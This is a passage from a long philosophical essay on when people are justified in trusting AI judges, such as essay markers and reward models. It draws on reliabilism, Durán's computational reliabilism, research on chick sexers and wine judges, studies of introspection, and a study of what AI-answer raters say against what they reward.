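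Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is closer to a person relying on a machine. In the passage quoted in *On Mr Truetemp's Lack of Virtue*, a surgeon implants a device that measures the temperature very accurately and makes Truetemp think of the result. Truetemp doesn't notice the sensor on his scalp, and he accepts these thoughts without knowing where they come from or ever checking a thermometer. Lehrer denies that Truetemp knows the temperature, so the case is about knowledge, while Norman's is about justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* gives a separate reliabilist theory for each.

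*Reliabilism, Truetemp and New Perceptual Faculties* replies that Lehrer's example leaves too much out. Real people who gain a new sense go through long and difficult adaptation, so the surgeon would have had to supply much new circuitry and skill along with the gadget. The paper suggests that once readers realise this, they stop thinking that Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified. But people adapting to a new sense can also compare it with their old ones, and they may seem justified because this gives them a track record that Truetemp lacks.

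First reactions to the Truetemp story also call for caution. In *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) found that people who had just read a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature than people who read about him first. Philosophers who reject reliabilism because they find it obvious that he doesn't know are therefore relying on an evaluative judgment that the order of cases can influence, and whose grounds need checking.

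Some philosophers also dispute the demand for responsibility. In *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, Zalabardo argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what rational and responsible belief requires. Goldman points out that animals and young children have no opinions about where their beliefs come from, and thinks many of their beliefs are justified anyway.

Ernest Sosa distinguishes two kinds of knowledge, so reliabilists and Lehrer can each be right about one. UC Davis' *Lecture Notes, Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7* explain that reliabilists are describing "animal knowledge", which requires the right connection to the truth but no reflection, while Lehrer is describing "reflective knowledge", which also requires a perspective on that connection. On this distinction, Truetemp has animal knowledge of the temperature but not reflective knowledge. The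 notes add that we are often tempted to credit computers with animal knowledge.

A headteacher who buys an untested AI marker is much like Truetemp. If the marker is good, most of her beliefs about the essays will be true, but she would hold them just as firmly if it were bad. She may still be justified under Goldman's amended principle, which allows a belief to be justified even if gathering new evidence would overturn it. A head who ignores complaints she has received from teachers about the marker is therefore unjustified, but one who never asked the teachers may be justified. This might be defensible as a theory of justified belief, but it doesn't help a head who is still deciding whether to buy, because she needs some evidence of which markers are reliable before she can follow the advice to buy a reliable one.

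### Which process is on trial?

If the head does ask for evidence, she needs to know what to rate. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate the difficulty with Smith, who looks out of her window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process in her eyes and brain happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only a type of process has one, and this process belongs to endlessly many types, such as seeing, identifying trees, judging by the shape of a leaf, and forming a belief indoors in the daytime. Their success rates differ, so reliabilism can't settle whether Smith's belief is justified until someone specifies which type counts.

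The same problem arises when a model judge ranks one history essay above another. All the descriptions below fit that verdict. The rates are invented.

| Description of the process | Right verdicts |
|---|---|
| This model, on anything people ask it to compare | 80% |
| This model on school essays | 88% |
| This model on school essays, with this judging prompt | 93% |
| The same, when the better essay is the shorter one | 55% |
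| This model, this prompt and this pair of essays, once | 0% or 100% |

A teacher who accepts the verdict looks justified on the third line but barely better than a guesser on the fourth. On the last line, a belief is justified exactly when it is true, which would make the theory pointless.

Goldman saw the problem in 1979 but had no full solution. He suggested that the relevant processes might be "content-neutral", meaning that they accept inputs on any subject. He wanted to exclude processes such as "believe whatever the Pope says", which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. For a model judge, the suggestion seems to favour measuring reliability across all subjects over measuring it on one kind of work. That is the wrong choice for a school, which has no use for the model's success with recipes.

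Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a general principle instead of picking a convenient type for each case, and the types it picks must give believable results. It must also make justification depend on reliability, which rules out sorting all processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence" and then calling the first type reliable. They find that everyday categories fail, because a hasty glance is enough to tell you that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories fail too, because one act of seeing is at once an electrochemical, a perceptual and a visual process. They call the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

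Part of the problem is easier with software. Nobody can repeat Smith's glance, but a tester can fix a model's weights, prompt and settings and run exactly that judge on a thousand pairs. In the notation of the first section, this settles J but not D, the range of cases, which accounts for most of the differences in the table. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman making a similar demand, for a method of determining the range over which to measure reliability.

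If a school chooses the narrowest range that contains its next case, it will have few cases on which to test the judge. If a judge is right on 9 pairs out of 10, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 55% to over 99%. If it is right on 900 out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 88% to 92%. The tester has to balance how closely the test essays match the next one against how many there are.

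This may be tolerable in practice. The school can report several rates, state the range each one covers, and check most carefully the lines where the model does badly. But Conee and Feldman's objection to Goldman still stands, because his theory is supposed to determine whether a particular belief is justified, and a list of rates doesn't determine that.

### Computational reliabilism

Goldman's theory covers only belief-forming processes inside the believer's nervous system, but when a teacher accepts a model's verdict, most of the processing has happened in a data centre. The philosopher Juan Durán has adapted the theory to cover such cases, first for computer simulations and then for machine learning, and calls the result computational reliabilism.

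In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. To make it reliable, people must specify, code and maintain it using what Durán calls reliability indicators, which are methods, skills and practices that make an algorithm more reliable and give people reason to trust it. None of them requires tracing how the algorithm reached a particular output. Durán compares such an algorithm to a microscope, which scientists trust because its makers used the laws of optics, trained people operate it, and a community of researchers can accept or reject what someone reports seeing.

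Some indicators concern technical performance. Developers of a system that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients with the same form of the disease. Developers can also learn from past failures. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses while showing its operators cryptic error messages.

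Other indicators connect the algorithm to existing knowledge. BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data for new uses of existing drugs, identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Its makers had built in established knowledge about how genes, diseases and drugs are related. Durán imagines a twin system that proposes the same drug from patterns in data alone, and argues that researchers should not believe its proposal until clinical trials or other evidence support it.

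The third group is social and covers how a community tests and disputes an algorithm's output. After the baricitinib announcement, other scientists warned that the drug might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with already weak immune systems. The team behind the proposal largely accepted the concern, and further laboratory work supported the drug. According to Durán, this debate helped establish when people could rely on the system and how much evidence they should ask for.

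A school could look for all three kinds of indicator in a model that marks essays. It could compare the model's choices with examiners' existing rankings of the same essays, check whether the judging criteria fit what teachers know about writing, and give teachers a way to dispute the results.

The indicators are reasons that somebody can cite, and Durán and his co-author Nico Formanek expected people to cite them. That makes their theory more useful than Goldman's to anyone choosing a model, but it also means they concede a good deal to BonJour, who had objected that Norman had no such reasons.

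The distinction between indicators outside the algorithm and explanations inside it is also unclear. Durán first presents BenevolentAI's knowledge graph, a map of links between drugs, genes and diseases, as an example of transparency, and later as part of what makes the system reliable. He admits he has no general rule for weighing the indicators when they conflict. If a school's marker agreed closely with examiners but seemed perverse to the school's English teachers, the school would have to decide for itself which mattered more.

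### Believing a verdict and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. They argue that if a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, doctors are justified in believing its results but not yet in acting on them.

Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the algorithm's result and say they are putting safety first, but they weigh the harms differently. Durán and Jongsma call decisions about diagnosis and treatment "fundamentally evaluative judgements".

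The separation works well here because the algorithm estimates a risk and people do the weighing. A model judge's verdict, such as "this essay is better" or "this post is harmful", already includes some of the weighing. The teacher can still decide whether to act on the verdict, but she can't easily separate the facts in it from the priorities.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency alone won't produce trust. To explain an opaque algorithm, developers often build a simpler model that imitates it. But someone must then explain why the simpler model deserves trust, and it may be opaque too. Mishra (2021), in *Transparent AI*, objects that Durán and Jongsma conflate different kinds of opacity and undervalue some of the methods for reducing it. In machine learning, "opacity" usually means the mismatch between calculations in a huge number of dimensions and reasoning on a human scale,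 and Mishra doesn't see why transparency methods couldn't overcome this mismatch.

Mishra's objection seems fair, and reliabilists have a further reason to accept it. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque algorithm, then a good record of predicting what the algorithm will do can justify trust in an explanation of it. A good record should therefore stop the regress that worries Durán and Jongsma for explanations as well as for algorithms.

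Other commentators asked where such systems belong in a clinic and how much weight doctors should give them. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, agree that these questions are still open. They never meant their list of indicators to be complete, and they accept the philosopher Thomas Grote's suggestion that a system's estimates of its own uncertainty could be added to it. They also agree with another commentator, Lang, that doctors don't need to be programmers but should be able to tell whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are any good. A doctor who can do this has a partial check on the algorithm. The check is weaker for judgments of taste, where calling an output "reasonable" may mean only that the critic judging it would have said the same.

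In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) draw the line between belief and action differently. They think most people who use machine learning are already reliabilists without knowing it, and for many purposes this is reasonable. An expert birdwatcher can be justified in identifying a pink-spotted flycatcher even if she can't say exactly how she does it, much as chick sexers reportedly sort chicks, and they apply the same reasoning to a well-trained classifier. But when a verdict can keep someone in prison, they argue, that person is entitled to contest it and to hold somebody accountable. A prisoner with a high score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, can't tell the program about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore want a moral "wrapper" of human procedures around such systems.

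They are right that a good success rate doesn't answer the prisoner. But opacity isn't really what stops him from arguing, since a simple points formula printed on a card would also ignore his circumstances if it didn't include them. Language models do accept new information, so a pupil could add an appeal to the judging prompt and get a different mark. The school would still have to find out whether the model responds to good appeals or just to insistent ones, and someone there would still have to answer for the result.

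Durán reports a related objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, that one terrible error can be reason to stop calling an algorithm reliable even if it barely changes the success rate. A facial recognition system might identify a thousand suspects correctly and then put an innocent person at a murder scene. Durán also cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, failed when the rocket's horizontal velocity was too large to store as a 16-bit integer. Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is missing, wrong or inadequate. Formal verification, for example, would have caught the Ariane fault.

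The wrongly identified suspect illustrates Humphreys's point better than the rocket does. In the suspect's case, the success rate may be perfectly accurate and still leave out what people most need to know, which is how bad the errors are. In the rocket's case, the earlier successes came from a different rocket with a different flight path, so the old success rate no longer applied.

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, respond to this sort of worry by requiring a higher success rate when the stakes are higher. They borrow a well-known example about a driver who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If little depends on it, most people would say that he knows the bank will be open. If a missed deposit would be disastrous, they may say that he doesn't know until he checks. Philosophers dispute whether stakes can change what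 someone knows. But even someone who thinks they can't may agree with Durán and Jongsma that acting requires more than believing, so the practical advice applies either way. A moderation model that is right 99% of the time still misjudges 10,000 posts in every million, and whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people who wrote them.

Schmidt and Blatt's other amendments are harder to do without. They point out that a person has to read an algorithm's output before it can become a belief. They discuss a robot that police could send into a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore belong to a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. The robot's radiation map is designed to detect solid sources, so an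 officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated room that looks clean on the map. Likewise, a teacher who knows that an automated marker favours long essays can use it more safely than one who doesn't.

Most users can't investigate such limits themselves. Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them, following public standards and subject to outside scrutiny. The certifiers would also check users' training. They would need a "construction model" listing the system's main parts, the design choices and the problems that its developers expect. This requires some knowledge of the system's internals, though well short of a mechanistic explanation. Certification solves the headteacher's problem better than anything in Goldman, because she can have good reasons to trust a marker without testing it herself, provided that the certifier had something to test it against.

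### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Goldman defines reliability as a tendency to produce truths. We can check a radiation map's accuracy with another instrument, but someone who certifies essay markers has no such instrument for checking whether the marks are correct.

Labels can hide the difficulty. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort just over 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. Durán reports that the network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would rank the pair correctly about 95% of the time. Durán reads the score as about 95% of photographs correctly classified, which is not strictly what it measures. When Wu and Zhang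 assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so it had not simply memorised the photographs.

Durán still denies that anyone was justified in believing the network's verdicts. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network's categories had no connection to any theory of why people commit crimes. His conclusion is right, but the network's accuracy about criminality was also untested. It did well at predicting which set a photograph came from, but nobody had tested it on whether a face shows that someone is a criminal, because there was no independent fact of that kind to test it on. A "better essay" label can mislead in the same way if it records only which essay an annotator chose.

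Disagreement about the standard can also look like a failure of the model. Recommendations from Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for choosing cancer treatments, matched those of local doctors much less often in South Korea and Denmark than its success in the United States had suggested. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. But Danish doctors may instead weigh the benefits and drawbacks of treatment differently, in which case the system may have applied its original standard just as well in Copenhagen as in New York. We can't determine from agreement rates which explanation is correct.

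Durán accommodates such cases by using "true" loosely, to mean good enough for the purpose at hand. This helps when people share a purpose, but in his own example about health, they don't. A programmer can define a healthy person as one whose measurements fall within the normal range, but a community that regards blood transfusions as harmful will count anyone who has had one as unhealthy. A system that uses the programmer's definition will apply it to everybody, and will score as accurate on a test based on the same definition.

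If testers use expert consensus as the standard, they can measure how often a model agrees with experts. But if the experts share a prejudice, a model can score well by sharing it. If there is no right answer, as with the goldfish poems, a model's choice can't be reliable or unreliable in Goldman's sense.

The most promising method is to test the model on cases where nobody disagrees. A tester can take a strong essay, shuffle its paragraphs, and check that the model prefers the original, much as Hume would have tested a palate with a known ingredient. A few hundred such pairs give the tester a success rate against a standard that everyone accepts. The school, however, wants help with two good essays that its teachers can't agree about. A model might notice shuffled paragraphs because the argument stops making sense, but choose between the two good essays by their vocabulary. If so, the school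 is relying on a process that the test didn't measure, and nobody can discover this by counting right answers, because the teachers don't agree on which answers are right.

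## Studies of human experts and of the reasons people give

Hatcheries can check expert judgments more easily than schools can, because a worker can cut open a day-old chick to confirm its sex. Philosophers often cite chick sexing as an example of expertise that can't be explained. In the usual telling, sexers glance at a chick and almost never make a mistake, but have no idea how they do it. If that account is accurate, chick sexing is a judgment that can be shown to be reliable even though its grounds are unknown.

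### What the chick sexers see

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what expert chick sexers were looking at. Egg producers want to remove males early, because males eat feed without laying and disturb the hens, but a cockerel's comb only appears about a month after hatching. In the late 1920s people in Japan worked out how to tell the sexes apart sooner, and in 1934 a Japanese delegation demonstrated the method to American hatcheries. The sexer presses outwards on the opening under the chick's tail to expose a pinhead-sized bump called the bead.

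The two psychologists watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years and spent about half a second looking at each. They gave him 18 published pictures of chicks' genitals and asked him to circle the part that mattered. When they compared the circled areas, they saw that the male beads bulged outwards while the female ones were flat or hollow. They sketched this difference, and Carlson agreed that it was the one to look for.

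They then tested 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing. The novices sorted the 18 pictures and got 60.5% right, slightly better than guessing. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a single sheet on where to find the bead and how its shape differs by sex. A male's looks round like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or like an upside-down pine tree. These novices sorted the pictures again in a new order and got 84% right. The other half, who repeated the test without reading the sheet, dropped from 59% to 54%. Five professional sexers, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored only 72%.

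The professionals reported a best accuracy at work of about 99.4%, at nearly a thousand birds an hour. The figure is believable because hatcheries kept careful records to calculate the sexers' pay. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone right less than about 97% of the time would have owed the hatchery money. The sexers did badly on the test mainly because the pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how often its type occurs, the professionals' expected score rose to 84%. They guess that the rest of the gap came from the use of still pictures, since a sexer who is unsure about a live chick can squeeze and release the bead and watch its shape change. In one picture, the printing made a hollow bead look rounded, and all five professionals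 got it wrong.

Biederman and Shiffrar also tested whether the professionals used the same cue as the instructed novices. For each picture, they calculated the share of each group that got it right, then correlated these shares across the 18 pictures. The correlation between novices and professionals was 0.21 before instruction and 0.82 afterwards, which was higher than the 0.57 between two halves of the professional group. So once the novices were looking at the shape of the bead, they found the same pictures hard as the professionals did.

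This is good evidence that professionals respond largely to shape, but it isn't conclusive. A picture with a blurred bead might be hard for anyone, whatever cue they used. The psychologists also worked out their rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so 84% may overstate how well the rule works on other chicks. They say that their novices couldn't have gone to work in a hatchery, where the job also takes skilled fingers. They also think that professionals recognise some rare types of chick by details that don't matter in ordinary birds. One sexer spoke of 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. Learning these types takes years, whereas the sexers estimated that they needed only two or three months to reach 95% accuracy.

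Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, also corrects the legend. Sexers do say that in many cases they don't know how they decide, and one reported seeing "nothing there" but knowing that the chick was a cockerel. But chick sexing is a poor example of knowledge that nobody can put into words, because farmers handled chicks for thousands of years without acquiring the skill, and it became common only after somebody found the cue and schools began to teach it. Horsey says that teachers pointed out the cues explicitly. This seems to conflict with the 1987 interviews, in which no sexer recalled seeing simple diagrams of the bead, and all described learning on live birds while an expert checked the results. Perhaps their teachers told them where to look and left them to work out the rest. The sexers did know that they were looking at the bead, and some called males "round" and females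 "pointy".

Chick sexers became reliable well before anybody wrote down the rule about shape. The grounds turned out to be fairly simple, and describing them helped beginners immediately. Horsey expects the same of other skills that feel like seeing a whole at a glance. Fluent readers, for example, seem to convert letters to sounds without noticing, although they think they recognise whole words. When psychologists asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", many said yes.

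Birdwatchers make similar snap identifications from a bird's general look, which they call its "jizz", although they usually want some other confirmation. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a distant wader whose jizz none of them recognised. When it came close, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail. The watchers had been relying on the tail without knowing it, so they couldn't have said in advance which birds would fool them.

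### When to trust an expert who can't explain

In 2009 Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists who had expected to disagree, wrote a joint paper about expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who quickly made good decisions without comparing options. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, including his own. In the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell how they would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt sure after seeing the figures.

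Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agree that intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This works only if the situation contains cues that indicate the right answer and the expert has had a chance to learn them through practice and good feedback. The expert doesn't need to be able to name the cues, just as a child can recognise a dog without being able to say how.

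Chick sexing meets both conditions about as well as any job could. A chick's sex is fixed, the bead usually reveals it, and a trainee sorts thousands of birds while an expert checks the results. But the feedback is incomplete. Some sexers admitted calling doubtful chicks male, which hid possible mistakes, because the hatchery had no use for males and presumably nobody raised those birds to check their sex.

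Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and drew up a list of cues, some of which had not appeared in any nursing or medical text. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the list, and it became the basis of a training course. The agreement between the two groups makes the list a well-supported stated reason, but the evidence that it is right is weaker than in the chick study, where Biederman and Shiffrar also taught their cue to beginners and measured the effect on their answers.

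Without these conditions, experience can make people confident without making their judgments reliable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that such events depend on so many accidents that nobody can find reliable early signs of them. Feedback can also mislead. They retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting people.

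Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging experts by their environment and their history of learning it, rather than by how confident they feel. They cite James Shanteau's review of professions, which found expertise in livestock judges, grain inspectors and test pilots, and poor performance in stockbrokers, college admissions officers and court judges. Nurses, doctors and auditors appeared on both lists because their performance varied by task. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud.

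This advice gives an outsider something to examine when no expert can state any grounds. But unless somebody has already measured how well a set of cues predicts the truth, the outsider has to guess whether the field is regular enough. Kahneman and Klein concede that Tetlock's result wasn't obvious before he did the work. Feedback is a further problem for judgments of quality. A teacher may mark thousands of essays, but she rarely learns that she ranked two of them the wrong way round. Usually she can learn only that a colleague disagreed.

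### Wine judges and repeated glasses

Similarly, wine judges have years of practice, but nothing settles whether a wine deserves a gold medal. An investigator can still check whether a judge gives the same wine similar scores at different tastings.

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested whether judges scored the same wine consistently, over four years and with between 65 and 70 judges a year. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines with three glasses from the same bottle hidden among them. Only about 10% of the judges kept their scores for the three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, so they may have been better at rejecting bad wine than at ranking good wine.

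A judge could have passed this test perfectly by giving every wine a silver, but inconsistency does limit how often a judge can be right. If he gives the same wine a bronze and then a gold, at least one of those medals is wrong. Hodgson could therefore show that many verdicts were unreliable without deciding which wines were good.

Wine judges agree with each other much less than chick sexers do. Two sexers who are each right about 99% of the time must agree on at least 98% of chicks. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reports that correlations between pairs of judges scoring the same wines at the 2019 California State Fair mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Agreement rates and correlations are different measures, but the judgments of two good chick sexers would be strongly correlated.

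Wine scores depend partly on things other than the wine. Bodington reports that tasters in one study rated New Jersey wines higher when told they came from California, and Californian wines lower when told they came from New Jersey. Scores also bunch just below the thresholds for medals. Music and the order of tasting affect scores too, and in one experiment people who knew a lot about wine were more affected by the order than people who knew little.

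Bodington also says that wine ratings aren't merely random. The correlations support this, since judges guessing at random would produce correlations near zero. The judges must have something in common, which could be an ability to recognise good wine or could partly be a shared bias. For example, red wines tend to score higher than white ones, so judges who preferred red would agree with each other to some extent.

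### A formula that beats the expert it copies

A rule drawn from an expert's verdicts might do better than the expert by averaging out some random mistakes. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 experiment in which Lewis Goldberg tested this idea on clinical psychologists.

Goldberg gave 29 clinicians the personality test results of 861 patients, and asked them to decide whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The patients' actual categories had been settled independently of the clinicians. Each test result consisted of scores on 11 scales, x₁ to x₁₁. For each clinician, Goldberg then found the weights that best reproduced that clinician's own answers with a simple sum:

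$$\text{predicted judgment} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{11}x_{11}$$

He set the formula's weights using the clinician's answers, not the true diagnoses. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Kahneman and Klein think the clinician's inconsistency is the only plausible explanation. A clinician who follows a sound rule will still apply it unevenly from case to case, while the formula always gives the same result for the same scores. They add that a large later review of judgment studies strongly supports the effect.

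So a rule derived from an expert's verdicts can be more accurate than the verdicts, at least in diagnosis. Sibley's man with no sensitivity to beauty, who generalised from what other people said, might have identified the delicate vases more accurately than they did, if such a rule could capture delicacy. Sibley would say that a rule can't capture delicacy by adding up separate features.

The formula removes the clinician's inconsistency but keeps his systematic errors. If he always gives too much weight to one misleading scale, the formula does too. A reward model trained on the judgments of many annotators has much the same limitation. It can average out their careless mistakes, and may predict the group's choice better than any one of them, but it cannot remove a bias that most of them share.

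Goldberg's weights also partly describe a judge's grounds, and he obtained them without asking the judge. This description is reliable only if the formula includes the right features. If the neatness of the form swayed a clinician, the formula would leave out that influence or assign it to a scale that happened to correlate with neatness.

### Asking people why

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that asking people for the grounds of their judgments often fails, because people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind them. In their best-known example, passers-by examined articles of clothing laid out in a row and said which was best. They chose the rightmost article disproportionately often. When the articles were identical nylon stockings, they chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. According to lecture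 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people gave other reasons when asked to explain their choice, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about why they chose something by using a theory about what would sensibly affect the choice, so their answers are right when the theory is right. Shoppers mention knit and softness because these are good reasons to choose stockings, and they would probably give the same reasons just as readily for stockings they had never touched. An observer with the same theory could have given the same explanation.

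Their claim was narrower than many later readers assumed. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that they doubted people's reports of causes but accepted that people know their own sensations and evaluations better than observers do. The shopper knows which pair she likes but may not know why. A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), similarly argues that people who take the stocking case as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is supposed to be about.

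*Stranger than Fiction* distinguishes three shoppers who might all say "I chose these because they're the brightest". Sylvia chose the right-hand pair of stockings because it really did look brightest to her, perhaps because of where it lay. She is wrong that the pair was brighter, but she gives her actual reason for choosing it. Roberto has no idea what influenced him and makes something up. Swati thinks she is being asked to defend her choice, so she looks for a good feature instead of trying to recall why she chose the pair. The experiment couldn't distinguish between these cases. If some of the shoppers were like Sylvia, their stated reasons were more incomplete than false, because they named the impression behind their choice but not the cue that caused it.

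People will also explain choices they never made. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the option a participant chose for another. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes how participants can fail to notice the swap, and many then give reasons for the option they had rejected. Those reasons can't describe what produced the choice, even if they sound sincere.

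The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), in which people made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films. Each option was described by nine attributes, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby. Afterwards participants said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, much as Goldberg had, but they allowed for people who took shortcuts such as looking at only one attribute. Older studies had assumed that everyone weighed every attribute, but only about 40% of these participants did.

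The average correlation between people's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out only lowered the averages for the two home studies to 0.75 and 0.82. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them.

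Morris and colleagues also tested whether participants were only inferring their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could. They showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger to guess the weights accurately. The strangers did clearly worse than the participants, even though the participants were not paid for accuracy. People therefore seem to have some private knowledge of how they choose. Participants were worse at describing how they combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly, compared with about 17% by chance.

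These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people invent most of their explanations. But the participants had an easier task than the shoppers. They saw the nine attributes in words, the researchers had told them at the start to notice how they were choosing, and they reported only on those attributes. A person could report all nine weights perfectly and still have been swayed by something else, such as which home appeared first. So people may be good at saying how much they care about a feature they know they are considering, but often miss cues that never occurred to them. These missed cues are the greater worry for anyone who wants to know a judge's grounds.

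### Whether giving reasons makes judgment worse

Asking people for reasons may also change their judgments. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings agreed less with the trained tasters' rankings than those of students who only tasted and rated the jams. One explanation is that people write down reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how lumpy the jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit.

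The experts' ranking is a debatable standard for what a student ought to like. Another experiment by Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by using the participants' own later opinions. People chose a poster to take home, and some were told to deliberate first. According to *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, the deliberators were less satisfied with their posters a few weeks later.

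That paper limits the harm to certain tasks. Deliberating makes people less likely to go with their first response, which is a good guide when a picture only has to please its owner. Deliberating should help on tasks where the first response is misleading. In an experiment in *First Is Best*, people chose between two pieces of chewing gum. Those who had to choose quickly took whichever came first 62% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had time to deliberate, so order had almost no effect on the second group.

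These findings don't establish that experts should never explain themselves. Thinking longer about gum is different from writing down reasons for liking jam, and neither is much like marking an essay, where the argument matters and the marker has to think to follow it. But requiring explanations could change the marks a school gives, so the school would have to compare marks given with and without written reasons to find out.

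### What people say they want from an AI model

The people who rate AI models' answers are judges too, and developers use their ratings to train reward models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what raters said mattered to them with what they rewarded. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people living in 35 countries rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models.

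Each participant first used sliders to rate how important it was that an AI model's answers be factual, helpful, well written, safe, creative, open to several viewpoints and in line with their own values. They then held about six conversations. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers used a computer to measure 12 features of each answer's text. Seven were rough stand-ins for the attributes on the sliders, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length.

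Leaving out some details, their model of the score that person i gives an answer in conversation c is

$$\text{score} = \alpha_c + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik})\,x_k + \text{effects of model and position} + \text{error}$$

Here α is the general level of scores in that conversation, x_k is how much of feature k the answer has, and β_k is the average reward for that feature. S_ik is how important the person said the matching attribute was, relative to the other attributes. If people who say they care more about safety also reward cautious wording more, γ for safety will be positive.

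Averaged over the seven attributes, γ was 0.09 points on the 100-point scale, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no effect. Length had the largest β of all the features. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others in its conversation scored 5.56 points higher. Answers with lists or headings also scored higher, while those with refusals or disclaimers scored lower. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference, although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

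Chen and colleagues offer three explanations for this other than a lack of self-knowledge, and their evidence makes each at least partly believable.

One possible explanation is that the researchers measured the wrong thing. Participants who value factual answers are presumably rewarding answers that seem factual. The researchers had used a count of numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for factuality, but it barely predicted which answers people perceived as factual. Length predicted this better. The researchers then used the average opinion that other participants had of each model on each attribute. With this measure, people who said they cared more about an attribute did give higher scores to models that others considered strong on it, and the average γ rose to 0.93. It fell back to about zero when the researchers deliberately mismatched the attributes, for example by pairing the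 importance of safety with models' reputation for creativity.

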